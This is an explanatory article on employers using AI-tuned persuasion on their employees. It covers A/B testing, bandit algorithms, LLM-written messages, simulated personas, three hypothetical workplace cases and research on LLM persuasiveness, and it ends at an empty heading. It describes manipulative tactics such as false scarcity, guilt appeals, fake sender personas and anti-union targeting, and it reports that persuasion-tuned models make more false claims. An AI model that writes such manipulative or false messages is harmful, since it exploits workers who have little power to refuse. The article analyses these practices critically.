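# Employer Use of AI-Optimized Persuasion on Employees and Its Limits

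## What is AI-optimized persuasion at work?

AI-optimized persuasion at work is an employer's use of artificial intelligence to write or choose messages meant to get more staff to do what the employer wants, such as finish a course, book a shift or cast a vote. The AI adjusts the messages based on how staff respond. The messages may be emails, chat notifications, texts or prompts in a scheduling app.

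AI-optimized persuasion at work combines two older practices. Consumer platforms have spent years testing the wording of notifications on their users, and employers have used ideas from behavioural economics to steer people without ordering them. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) surveys the platforms' work and highlights a trial at the food-delivery company DoorDash, where changing only how messages framed the same recommended item increased engagement by 1.8% over the company's personalized templates. Google was an early adopter of the behavioural approach. *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges* (Nyman, 2023) recounts how Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, described using small prompts to promote healthier habits and better security. Bock later co-founded Humu, which sold such prompts to other employers. The trade publication HR Dive reported Humu's sale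 to Perceptyx, a large supplier of employee surveys.

### Variants, responses and selection

A message campaign counts as AI-optimized persuasion only if it has three parts. The first is several versions of a message, which language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made quick and easy to produce. Perceptyx reported in June 2026 that a tool it uses on its own staff turned one uploaded document into three finished prompts in under two minutes. The employee running the tool spent most of the remaining time editing.

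The employer must also record whether recipients open the message, press a reply button, finish the course or take the shift. The cleanest method is an A/B test, in which the employer sends different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results.

The next step is selection, in which the version that drew more of the wanted response goes to everyone else or becomes the starting point for the next campaign. Software can do this for each person separately. In one arm of a field study of health messages, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), an algorithm picked the type of message, a language model worded it, and the algorithm used recipients' ratings to make its next choice. A communications officer can also make the selection by comparing results. The internal-email vendor Workshop, in *How to write subject lines for internal emails that actually work*,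 advises customers to let its AI suggest subject lines, run A/B tests on them and keep a bank of past winners, with a person making the final call. The model in a rival product, PoliteMail's *Ai/B Testing* tool, instead predicts which of two subject lines will get more opens before anyone receives either.

In Perceptyx's own use, one set of prompts reached 1,042 people and drew reactions at a rate 11 points above usual, but the company does not describe replacing the other prompts with the ones that perform better.

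The employer's choice of metric matters a good deal. The email vendors mostly optimize for opens, and an employer who does so gets more people to look at staff email. An employer who uses the same tools to optimize for sign-ups or votes is trying to change what people do with their time or how they vote.

### What falls outside

Most AI-written workplace email is not AI-optimized persuasion. A manager who asks a chatbot to polish a note of congratulation sends one version once and learns nothing from the response. The problem with such email is mainly that it can seem insincere. HR Reporter's *Using AI for internal communications?* describes a 2025 study in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about a supervisor's congratulatory email written with low, medium or high AI assistance. Readers found the AI-assisted messages clear and professional, but their trust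 fell as the level of assistance rose. One respondent wondered why someone who needed AI to write such a message was a manager.

An order makes refusal a breach of duty, while persuasion leaves the employee a choice, at least officially. Pay incentives also leave a choice, but they change what the options are worth. A Sunday bonus makes working Sunday more valuable, whereas a better-worded invitation leaves the pay unchanged. Nyman similarly treats AI-driven nudges as software meant to steer workers without rewards or sanctions. When a message announces a bonus, the bonus is an incentive, and only the tuning of the announcement is persuasion.

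The last related practice is automated management, in which software makes decisions about employees, such as assigning shifts, scoring performance or flagging people for dismissal. AI-optimized persuasion instead tries to influence decisions that employees make themselves. The two can share data, however, and employees cannot easily tell whether they do. For example, a firm that records which invitations an employee declines, in order to improve the next one, could also use that record in a reliability score.

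### Nudge, persuasion, manipulation

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge should also be easy to avoid. One of their examples is a canteen that puts the salad first in the buffet, where diners can walk past it. *Trust and Ethical Influence in Organizational Nudging* (Zervas and Triantari, 2025) gives a workplace example: a reminder email that encourages people to complete a training programme, in place of strict rules. Many nudges involve no message, such as a printer that defaults to black and white. A tuned message can also be more than a nudge, since it can use argument, pleading or fear.

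Persuasion, broadly, is any attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Philosophers use a narrower term, rational persuasion, for giving people reasons and leaving them to weigh those reasons themselves. A workplace email that states the hours and pay of a shift and asks who is interested comes close to rational persuasion.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion. It opens with tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as exaggerating the advantages of an option, making someone feel guilty, playing on a fear, warning of friends' disapproval, and nagging. Several of these have obvious workplace equivalents. For example, a McKinsey article that Nyman quotes recommends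 AI prompts delivered with "intelligent, deliberate repetition", which some recipients might consider nagging. Noggle's *Manipulation in politics* (2021) classes manipulation as a form of power because it gets people to do things they were not at first inclined to do, and considers it hard to distinguish from persuasion and coercion. Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation is defined by hiddenness, pressure or the bypassing of reason.

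Tuning messages by counting responses doesn't distinguish a message that worked because it was clear from one that worked because it made people feel guilty. Agrawal makes this point about consumer notifications, where manipulative framing can produce a high click rate, and gives false scarcity ("Only 1 left!" when the warehouse is full) as an example of a language model crossing into manipulation. Unless someone limits what the model may write, tuning will keep whatever gets responses.

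### How an employer differs from an advertiser or a government

In the United States, people have a legal right to unsubscribe from marketing email. Marketers must offer an opt-out and honour it within ten business days, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 for each offending email. Email that provides information about an employment relationship or employee benefits is exempt from most of these rules. The exemption is sensible, since a firm could hardly function if staff unsubscribed from payroll notices, but it leaves employees without a comparable way to opt out. Ignoring the channel is a poor substitute when it also carries the rota and the payslip.

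An employer also starts with more information than an advertiser, who often has to infer what a customer is like from browsing and purchases. The employer already has each person's salary, job grade, schedule and length of service. Workshop tells its customers that any field in their personnel system can go into a message, from exemption status to T-shirt size. It also suggests sending email in a manager's name, because people are more likely to open a message from someone they know.

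Governments also hold personal data, and few people can easily leave a country. But citizens can vote a government out, while employees seldom choose their managers.

Refusing an employer's request can also have consequences for the employee. The employer can reward, discipline or dismiss the employee, who has no equivalent power in return. This power asymmetry affects even polite requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has addressed it in guidance on personal data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), an employee is unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request for consent without fearing, or actually running, a risk of harm, so consent at work can be free only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines concern data rather than requests such as working on Saturday,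 but the employee depends on the employer in the same way in both cases.

In much of continental Europe, the employees of a workplace elect a works council, which acts as a collective counterweight to the employer. The law gives the council rights to information and consultation and, on some subjects, the power to hold up a measure until the two sides agree or an arbitrator rules. A works council is separate from a union, which people join as members, and has no equivalent in American workplaces.

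### Three cases at one firm

Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, some in the European Union and some in the United States. It sends them messages through software that drafts versions with a language model, records what each recipient does and then sends more of the versions that work. The firm uses this software for three purposes.

Case A is a firm's reminders to finish a required yearly safety course, which some employees put off every year. The software varies the wording, sender and hour of the reminders to maximize the share of overdue employees who finish by the deadline. Employees gain a safer workplace, and the firm gains fewer accidents and a clean record to show inspectors. Ignoring a reminder carries no penalty in itself. Skipping the course may bring discipline, but that risk comes from the rule and would exist without the reminders. A language model can also do little to improve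 these messages. Agrawal argues that AI-written wording is useful when a message can plausibly be framed in several ways and readers respond to nuance, and that plain templates remain better for fixed notices such as password resets. A training deadline is close to a fixed notice, although a reminder that "your team is the last to finish" already uses peer pressure.

In Case B, a firm sends employees messages inviting them to work voluntary weekend shifts. It may not compel anyone to work these shifts, and the messages do not change the weekend pay rate. Software selects the messages to get as many acceptances as possible. One version gives the hours and the pay. Another mentions that the recipient's teammates will be short-handed. A third arrives on Thursday evening and points out that one more shift would bring this month's earnings level with last month's. After some weeks, the software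 detects that new employees tend to respond to the message about teammates, while parents of young children tend to respond to the one about earnings, and it sends each group the version it responds to.

The firm gets cover without paying agency fees or a higher rate. If the invitation goes to all 10,000, a version that raises acceptance by one percentage point fills 100 more places. Employees who accept earn the pay but give up their weekend. Whether that was a good trade depends on their sleep, their family and whether they regret it, none of which the software records. The nearest real precedent is the ride-hailing company Uber, which was criticized in 2016 for using nudge techniques to keep drivers on the road longer. Nyman calls the episode one of the most iconic of its kind.

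Employees may start accepting shifts out of caution even when declining carries no formal penalty and nobody has been punished for it. A refusal leaves a record, the employee does not know who reads it, and the manager whose name is on the message may also decide on promotions and holiday dates.

In Case C, a union wants to represent the firm's employees, and management sends them messages urging them to vote against it. Because the ballot is secret, the software cannot optimize for votes directly, so it uses stand-ins such as who opens the message, who watches the video to the end, and how people answer a short survey about their "concerns". The firm gains if the union loses, since it keeps more control over pay and schedules. The vote is meant to settle whether the employees gain too, and they will disagree about that. Some expect better pay from collective bargaining, while others expect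 only to pay dues.

A secret ballot protects an employee who quietly votes yes more than one who answers the survey frankly or writes back to object. The responses used to tune the messages also give management a rough picture of who leans which way, and an employee who suspects this has reason to keep quiet, even where the law forbids reprisals. Small effects matter more in a vote than in decisions about training or shifts. If all 10,000 employees vote, switching one per cent of them from yes to no moves 100 votes and changes the margin by 200, and the result applies to the whole workforce, including those the messages didn't sway.

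## How is a message tuned on employees, and who does it?

Tuning is a loop in which the responses to one round of messages shape the next. The weekend-shift invitations in Case B involve most of its steps.

### Choosing a target and gathering data

ChangeEngine's *Intelligent Nudging*, a guide from a vendor of workplace messaging software, tells customers to start with one observable action, such as finishing a compliance module, and one main measure of success. In Case B the measure is the share of invited employees who accept a shift. The guide also advises against nudging where the "right" action is subjective, which seems to rule out the anti-union messages of Case C.

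A message can change behaviour without getting many reactions. Perceptyx sent 26 of its own leaders a prompt to tell a promising colleague that someone had noticed their work. The reaction rate was modest, so software tuned on that measure would have dropped the prompt. But a vice president acted on it, and the company counts this among the clearest behaviour changes it saw.

The employer then assembles data on the recipients. Besides the personnel file, ChangeEngine lists how quickly someone responded in the past, which device they use, how full their calendar is and which message lengths worked on them before, though it also tells customers to collect as little as possible. Some employers could draw on much more. The trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, a policy body of mostly rich countries, reports that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, against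 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan (TUAC, 2025). In Case B, less intrusive data would be enough to find the new employees and the parents, such as past answers to invitations, start dates and the list of dependants on a health plan.

### Writing the versions

ChangeEngine recommends three short versions, each with a different angle. A language model can probably draft these well enough. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a personnel officer and write emails for awkward workplace situations. People passed 23.5% of the scenarios and language models passed 48% to 54%, while human drafts rewritten by a model could beat both. A language model graded the emails using a scoring guide, so the results are weak evidence of how employees would receive them.

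A model can write fluent text that is wrong. Besides false scarcity, Agrawal warns of out-of-date arrival times in food-delivery notifications, and recommends giving the model current records to write from. In Case B, a message saying that teammates will be short-handed on Saturday should be based on Saturday's rota. Otherwise the model may make that claim because it is common in such messages.

### Screening on simulated employees

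An employer can test a message on simulated employees before any real employee sees it. The usual method is to give a language model a description of a person, called a persona, and ask how that person would respond. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes automated A/B tests in which personas browse live web pages to estimate the effect of a change before it launches. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes simulating a firm's actual employees from personnel records and psychological questionnaires, so that leaders can query the simulated workforce whenever they like. The firm would choose the data in consultation with those employees. The proposal is about policies, but a firm could use the same simulation to test hundreds of draft messages without bothering real employees.

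AI personas may not answer as real employees would. *Using AI-Simulated Personas to Explore Motivational Interventions* (Westover, 2026) tested motivational messages on 240 personas, 80 from each of three language models. Each persona had a personality, age, country of origin and work history, and played a new employee hired to phone university alumni for donations. A third got ordinary training. Another third also heard about a student whom a scholarship had helped, and the rest worked through a guided reflection on the meaning of the job. Average motivation ratings were 4.89 with ordinary training, 8.07 with the story and 8.90 with the reflection.

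Those gaps are far too large. Measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, Westover's effects are 3.15 for the story and 3.97 for the reflection. Westover reports that studies of people typically find 0.28 to 0.45 for contact with beneficiaries and 0.40 to 0.60 for exercises like the reflection. Part of the excess comes from dividing by a measure of spread that leaves out stable differences between personas. Dividing by the total spread lowers 3.15 to about 2.3, which is still five times the top of the human range for contact with beneficiaries.

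The three models agreed closely, and the choice of model explained only 3% to 4% of the variation. This agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text can share the same errors. Personas from countries that Westover classed as collectivist also responded more strongly and talked more about community. Westover cautions that this may reflect stereotypes in the training data. That would be a serious problem for an employer who wants to know which appeal works on which group.

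Agreement between models also seems to depend on the task. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) gave a 24-question workplace survey to 114 synthetic workers in industries such as mining and transport. Switching between two models changed the answers more than repeating the survey on the same model did. Nearly 65% of the answers were neutral. When the description of the workplace became more supportive, all 114 workers gave more favourable answers, whereas some people in a real workforce wouldn't. Simulation may be useful for discarding clumsy drafts, but it can't predict how many people will accept a shift. Westover recommends it only for early exploration.

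### The A/B test

The employer has to send the messages to find that out. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen employees get the version that states the hours and pay, and another 1,000 get the version about short-handed teammates. If 100 people in the first group and 120 in the second accept, the acceptance rates are 10% and 12%, a difference of two percentage points.

That difference could easily be luck. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values for the true difference, runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 points, so the teammate version might even be slightly worse. The employer can work out beforehand how many people a reliable test needs:

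n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of employees per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 12%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, the squared difference is 0.0004, and n is about 3,840.

| First version's rate | Second version's rate | Employees needed per version |
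|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |

A firm with 10,000 employees can therefore detect a two-point difference only by testing on most of its staff, and it can't reliably detect a one-point difference in a single round. ChangeEngine suggests a test large enough to detect a difference of three to five points. It also advises keeping 10% to 20% of people as a holdout that gets no message, because some employees would have taken the shift anyway.

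### Handing over to a bandit

An A/B test sends half the group the weaker version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm sends more people the better version while the campaign is running. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler faces a similar problem in trying to find the best of several machines while paying for every pull.

The most common bandit method is Thompson sampling. For each version, the software keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible acceptance rate is given the results so far. Two numbers define the curve, the acceptances plus one and the refusals plus one. After the pilot, these are 101 and 901 for the hours-and-pay version and 121 and 881 for the teammate version. Yan's *Bandits for Recommender Systems* describes DoorDash using the same kind of curve, based on counts of past orders, to choose which cuisines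 to show a customer.

For each employee, the software draws one rate at random from each version's curve and sends the version with the higher draw. If the first employee's draws are 10.4% for the hours-and-pay version and 11.8% for the teammate version, that employee gets the teammate message. If the next employee's draws are 11.3% and 10.9%, the software sends the hours-and-pay message. Over many employees, the teammate version has the higher draw about 92% of the time.

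Each response then changes the curves. If the first employee accepts, the teammate version's numbers become 122 and 881, and if not, they become 121 and 882. The software can update in batches instead, and DoorDash's general bandit platform typically recomputes results once a day. If the next batch is 1,000 invitations, about 920 carry the teammate message. Suppose 110 of those 920 employees accept, and 8 of the other 80 do. The teammate version's share of the following batch then rises to about 95%.

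The bandit acts on the pilot result almost at once, even though the result was too weak to pass an ordinary significance test. This is reasonable for the employer, since sending the slightly worse of two invitations does little harm and the software keeps checking which one works better. At the assumed rates, the batch of 1,000 yields about 118 acceptances, compared with 110 from an even split.

A contextual bandit also uses facts about each recipient, so different groups can get different messages. It can also choose when to send them. Agrawal cites the language-learning app Duolingo, which uses Thompson sampling to time its reminders. Finer targeting needs more data. Four groups of employees and three versions make twelve pairings, so one invitation to each of 10,000 people gives about 830 results per pairing. By the table above, that is enough to detect a gap of five points but not three.

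### Combining a bandit with a language model

Bandits choose from a fixed list of options, while a language model can write a different message for each person. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested ways to combine them in a 30-day trial of messages encouraging people to walk more. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 actively took part. Each day they answered questions about their confidence, their openness to encouragement from others and whether they focused more on gains or on avoiding losses. They also wrote a short note about their day, then received one message and rated it from 1 to 5.

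Every message belonged to one of four types: a prompt to review one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, or a comparison with other people. Each day the software randomly assigned each participant to one of five methods for producing messages. Two methods used fixed templates; one chose the type at random, and the other used a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling. In two others, a language model chose the type and wrote the message, and in one of these it was also given the person's last ten days of messages and ratings. In the fifth, the hybrid, the bandit chose the type and the language model wrote the text.

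Across 941 rated messages, the templates averaged 2.62 when chosen at random and 2.76 when the bandit chose them. The three methods with a language model averaged 3.79 to 3.89, with no clear difference among them. So nearly all the improvement came from the language model's writing. Song and colleagues still favour the hybrid because its rule for choosing a type is explicit and it uses less of the language model's capacity. They also note that the templates were much shorter than the generated messages, so participants may have taken length itself as a sign of personal attention.

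The bandit may have added so little partly because its formula predicts a rating by adding two terms, one for the person's answers that day and one for the message type. The first term is the same for all four types, so it can't change which type gets the highest predicted rating. As written, the formula favors the type that works best overall, regardless of the reader. Case B's software, which sends new employees one appeal and parents another, would need a separate term for each pairing of group and message.

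The trial also measured participants' liking of the messages more than their behaviour. Only 28 participants completed matching motivation surveys before and after, and the changes were small and mixed. Messages about the downsides of inactivity got the lowest average rating, 2.93. They might do better on a measure of behaviour, since an employee may take a shift despite disliking the message that promoted it.

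### Anything that raises the measure

Suppose the language model in Case B also writes a version saying that only two weekend places are left, when there are forty. The firm sends it to 1,000 employees and 140 accept. Thompson sampling will then use this version for about nine in ten of the next invitations, because the curves are based only on acceptances and refusals.

Privacy International's *Uber uses psychological manipulation to keep drivers at the wheel* recounts that male managers adopted female personas when contacting drivers because this appeared to increase engagement. People chose this deception, but an algorithm tuned to increase engagement could select it on the same basis.

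The employer can change the objective by subtracting a penalty for harm. Suppose 40 of the 140 people who accepted the false message later cancel or report regret, against 10 of the 120 who accepted the teammate message. If each of these cases offsets one acceptance, the teammate message wins, 110 to 100. If each offsets half an acceptance, the false message wins, 120 to 115. The two tie at two-thirds of an acceptance. Someone at the firm has to set that weight, and a manager who is short of weekend staff has an incentive to set it low.

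It is better to have a person or a program check each version's claims against the rota before it goes out than to penalize false claims, because a penalty would let a false message run as long as it worked well enough. People also feel regret only after the weekend, and by then daily updates will already have moved most invitations to the winning version.

Bandits make such side effects harder to find. DoorDash engineers warn that bandits make it much harder to draw conclusions about any metric outside the reward, whereas after an A/B test a team can analyse whatever it recorded, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). In the Case B example, only 80 of the 1,000 people in the second batch got the hours-and-pay version. If 1% of recipients complained about it, the firm would expect fewer than one complaint, too few to compare with the teammate version.

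ChangeEngine's guide advises customers to protect employees by capping the number of messages per week, letting people opt out, pausing a campaign when complaints pass a threshold and making claims about colleagues only when they are true. But it also recommends "uplift modelling", which targets people whom a message is likely to sway and skips those who would act anyway. For a safety course this just means less email, but for weekend shifts it concentrates the invitations on employees who would otherwise have stayed at home.

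### Who does this to workers?

Humu was the best-known attempt at this in ordinary offices and shops. According to a New York Times account quoted in Harvard D3's *Nudging your way to the top?*, it used AI to search employee surveys for the one or two behaviour changes that would most improve the workforce's happiness, then sent emails and texts prompting individuals to take small steps towards them. The salad chain Sweetgreen was a customer.

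It is unclear how far Humu tuned the messages themselves. *Employee Engagement 3.0* (Bersin, 2018), an analyst's report on the launch, describes a "nudge engine" made of carefully developed rules. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *Humu Inc*, says the nudges adapt over time to the timing, wording and motivational techniques that influence each employee, which would make the system a contextual bandit or something similar. But Humu's sales page, *How Nudges Work*, offers customers only the ability to track engagement and adjust the topics.

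Humu had raised over $100 million and had about 35 to 40 customers when Perceptyx bought it in August 2023, according to *Perceptyx Acquires Humu* (Bersin, 2023). Perceptyx had more than 650 large customers. Bersin thinks Humu's product was hard to understand as a general solution and had to compete with survey tools that companies had already paid for, at a time when notifications were interrupting people every minute. Perceptyx (2023) said in its press release on the purchase that Humu's customers had reported lasting behaviour change in 81% of employees, but it didn't mention a comparison group.

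Perceptyx now sells a product that does part of this tuning. According to its customer help page, *Work with Intelligent Nudges*, an employee can answer a suggestion with "Yes", "No" or "I already do this", and the company uses such feedback to refine its nudges and make them more personal. The software also sorts employees into four types, from "Activator" to "Inactive", by how much they engage. The standard nudges come from a library of about 3,500. Perceptyx tried AI-written nudges on its own staff, sending them out by level of seniority with a line explaining where each came from. Neither the help page nor the account of that trial mentions random assignment or an algorithm that chooses between wordings.

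The clearest documented use of a bandit on workers comes from DoorDash. *Using a Multi-Armed Bandit with Thompson Sampling to Identify Responsive Dashers* (Sharma, 2022) explains that when too few couriers are on the road, the company messages some of them that orders are plentiful and that they should start work. Thompson sampling helps tune the choice of recipients. The request is close to the one in Case B, though couriers on such apps mostly work as contractors and choose their own hours.

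When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app reminded them that they were close to an earnings target. Privacy International says Uber also loaded the next fare automatically, which it compares to binge-watching television, and used game-style graphics and awards of little value. Uber was experimenting with these techniques before language models could write the messages. Case B's message about last month's earnings also uses a target to motivate.

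### How common is it?

Surveys cover management software but provide little information about the messages themselves. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of algorithmic management, meaning software that automates or supports managers' tasks. About 90% of US managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The 15 uses include setting schedules, tracking location and scoring performance, but not choosing or testing messages. The tools need not involve AI.

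Worker surveys give lower figures, partly because a firm counts as a user even if its software affects only some of its staff. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that software automatically sets schedules for 24% of EU workers and assigns tasks to 21%. Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, reports in *A new world of work* that only 10% of the workers it surveyed said a computer program determined, to a large or some extent, when they worked, and 16% said the same of their tasks. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of workplaces automated decisions that managers traditionally made. The figures differ mostly because of who answered and how the question was worded.

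The Joint Research Centre found that 30% of EU workers use AI in their jobs, most often for writing, so drafting with AI is clearly widespread. Evidence for the full loop, which combines AI-written versions, random tests, a bandit algorithm and personalization, comes from outside employment. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a system for a consumer app that automates the content, timing, frequency and wording of messages, and uses Thompson sampling to raise engagement. For messages to workers, DoorDash has documented the bandit algorithm, Perceptyx has documented AI drafting and feedback, and ChangeEngine has documented a recipe for the full loop. An employer running the full loop on its own staff has little reason to publish that, so the practice could be more common than the record suggests.

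A firm with 500 employees is also too small to run even the smallest test in the table, which needs 680 people per version. It would have to repeat its tests for months or rely on a vendor that learns from many customers at once.

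## How persuasive is AI in controlled experiments?

An employer's own tests can show which of two messages works better on its staff, but not how persuasive AI is in general. The best evidence on general persuasiveness comes from experiments on the public, nearly all of them about politics. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a language model that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points, so an effect of 9 points does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

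### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

Most workplace messages are not conversations, so the study's test of plain text is relevant here. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so a single message was about two-thirds as persuasive as a chat. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages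 were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a three-point difference is easy to miss in their smaller samples.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes added to the effect of a conversation:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
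| Picking the best of at least 12 drafts, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 drafts, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personalizing the arguments | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The gains come from separate comparisons and cannot simply be added together. The estimated effect of combining the most persuasive settings was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

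The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's later training. This difference in training affected persuasiveness by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted for a model with a hundred times the computing power. An employer does not control this training, but it may get a more persuasive model without asking for one whenever its vendor upgrades.

Picking the best of several drafts is much like the tuning loop an employer would run. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a given person's opinion. At each turn, the chat model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, retraining open models on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier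 conversations, made no clear difference. Commercial models gained less from selection, perhaps because their drafts were similar. An employer that A/B tests three versions of an email written by a good model may likewise find little difference between them because the drafts are nearly identical.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models to one of eight prompts. The most successful was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than that basic instruction. One recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, "deep canvassing", relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better when people use them.

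The advantage of the facts prompt has not been consistent across newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same prompt to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall benefit. The prompt helped Claude and Grok but made GPT-5 less persuasive. GPT-5 raised the share of participants who supported the position it argued for by 20 points with a plain prompt, but by only 11 with the facts prompt. An employer that has found a good prompt would have to test it again after every change of model.

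### Persuasion against accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the facts prompt, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combination of settings, the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

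The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one condition, researchers told a model to make information up, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Study co-author David Rand told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims produces more inaccurate ones.

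If so, the risk depends on how many claims the employer can make. A weekend-shift invitation in Case B needs only a few easily checked facts, while the anti-union campaign in Case C can include dozens of claims about dues, strikes and other firms, many of them hard to check.

Checking claims one by one also misses what a message leaves out. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes Rand as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". In Case C, an email could give the exact cost of union dues but leave out pay at unionized firms.

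### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a choice between two famous politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

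In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that support for the candidate a chatbot favoured rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not quite comparable, since moving along a scale is easier than changing a vote. The chatbots were more persuasive when discussing policies than personalities, and they persuaded opponents more than they mobilized supporters.

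Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 elections there. In all three countries, according to Science News, the chats moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. The effect was much larger in Massachusetts, where chats about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs produced shifts that reached double digits. Probably few people there had firm views on psychedelics, while nearly everyone had firm views on Trump. Employees who have never worked at a unionized firm may be more like the Massachusetts voters, and if so, Case C's messages could have more effect than the presidential result suggests.

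Much of the effect fades within a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect remained after that time, and Hackenburg and colleagues found in their first experiment that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. The fading hardly matters for a shift invitation, which people accept or decline at once, but in a union campaign it gives management a reason to concentrate its messages in the last days before the vote.

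### AI against human persuaders

An employer deciding whether to replace its communications staff with a model would want to know which is more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. They found no overall difference. The pooled effect was g = 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.)

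The results behind this average varied a good deal, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and topic together, interactive chats did better than single messages by about half a standard deviation. But they fitted that analysis to only 12 results and warn against relying on it. Their search also ended in May 2025, and the studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old.

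*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and covered many kinds of AI communicators. AI and people did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing stated intentions. In one-way communication, which includes most staff email, AI had the larger effect on behaviour.

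Newer models seem to be more persuasive than at least one professional product, the campaign advertisement. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video advertisement raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 points, while chats with four models raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the models shifted views by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier study. But the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and over 600 words from the model. Some of the gap may come from the extra time rather than better arguments.

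For tuning, a tie with human writers is already enough, since a model can write many more versions.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

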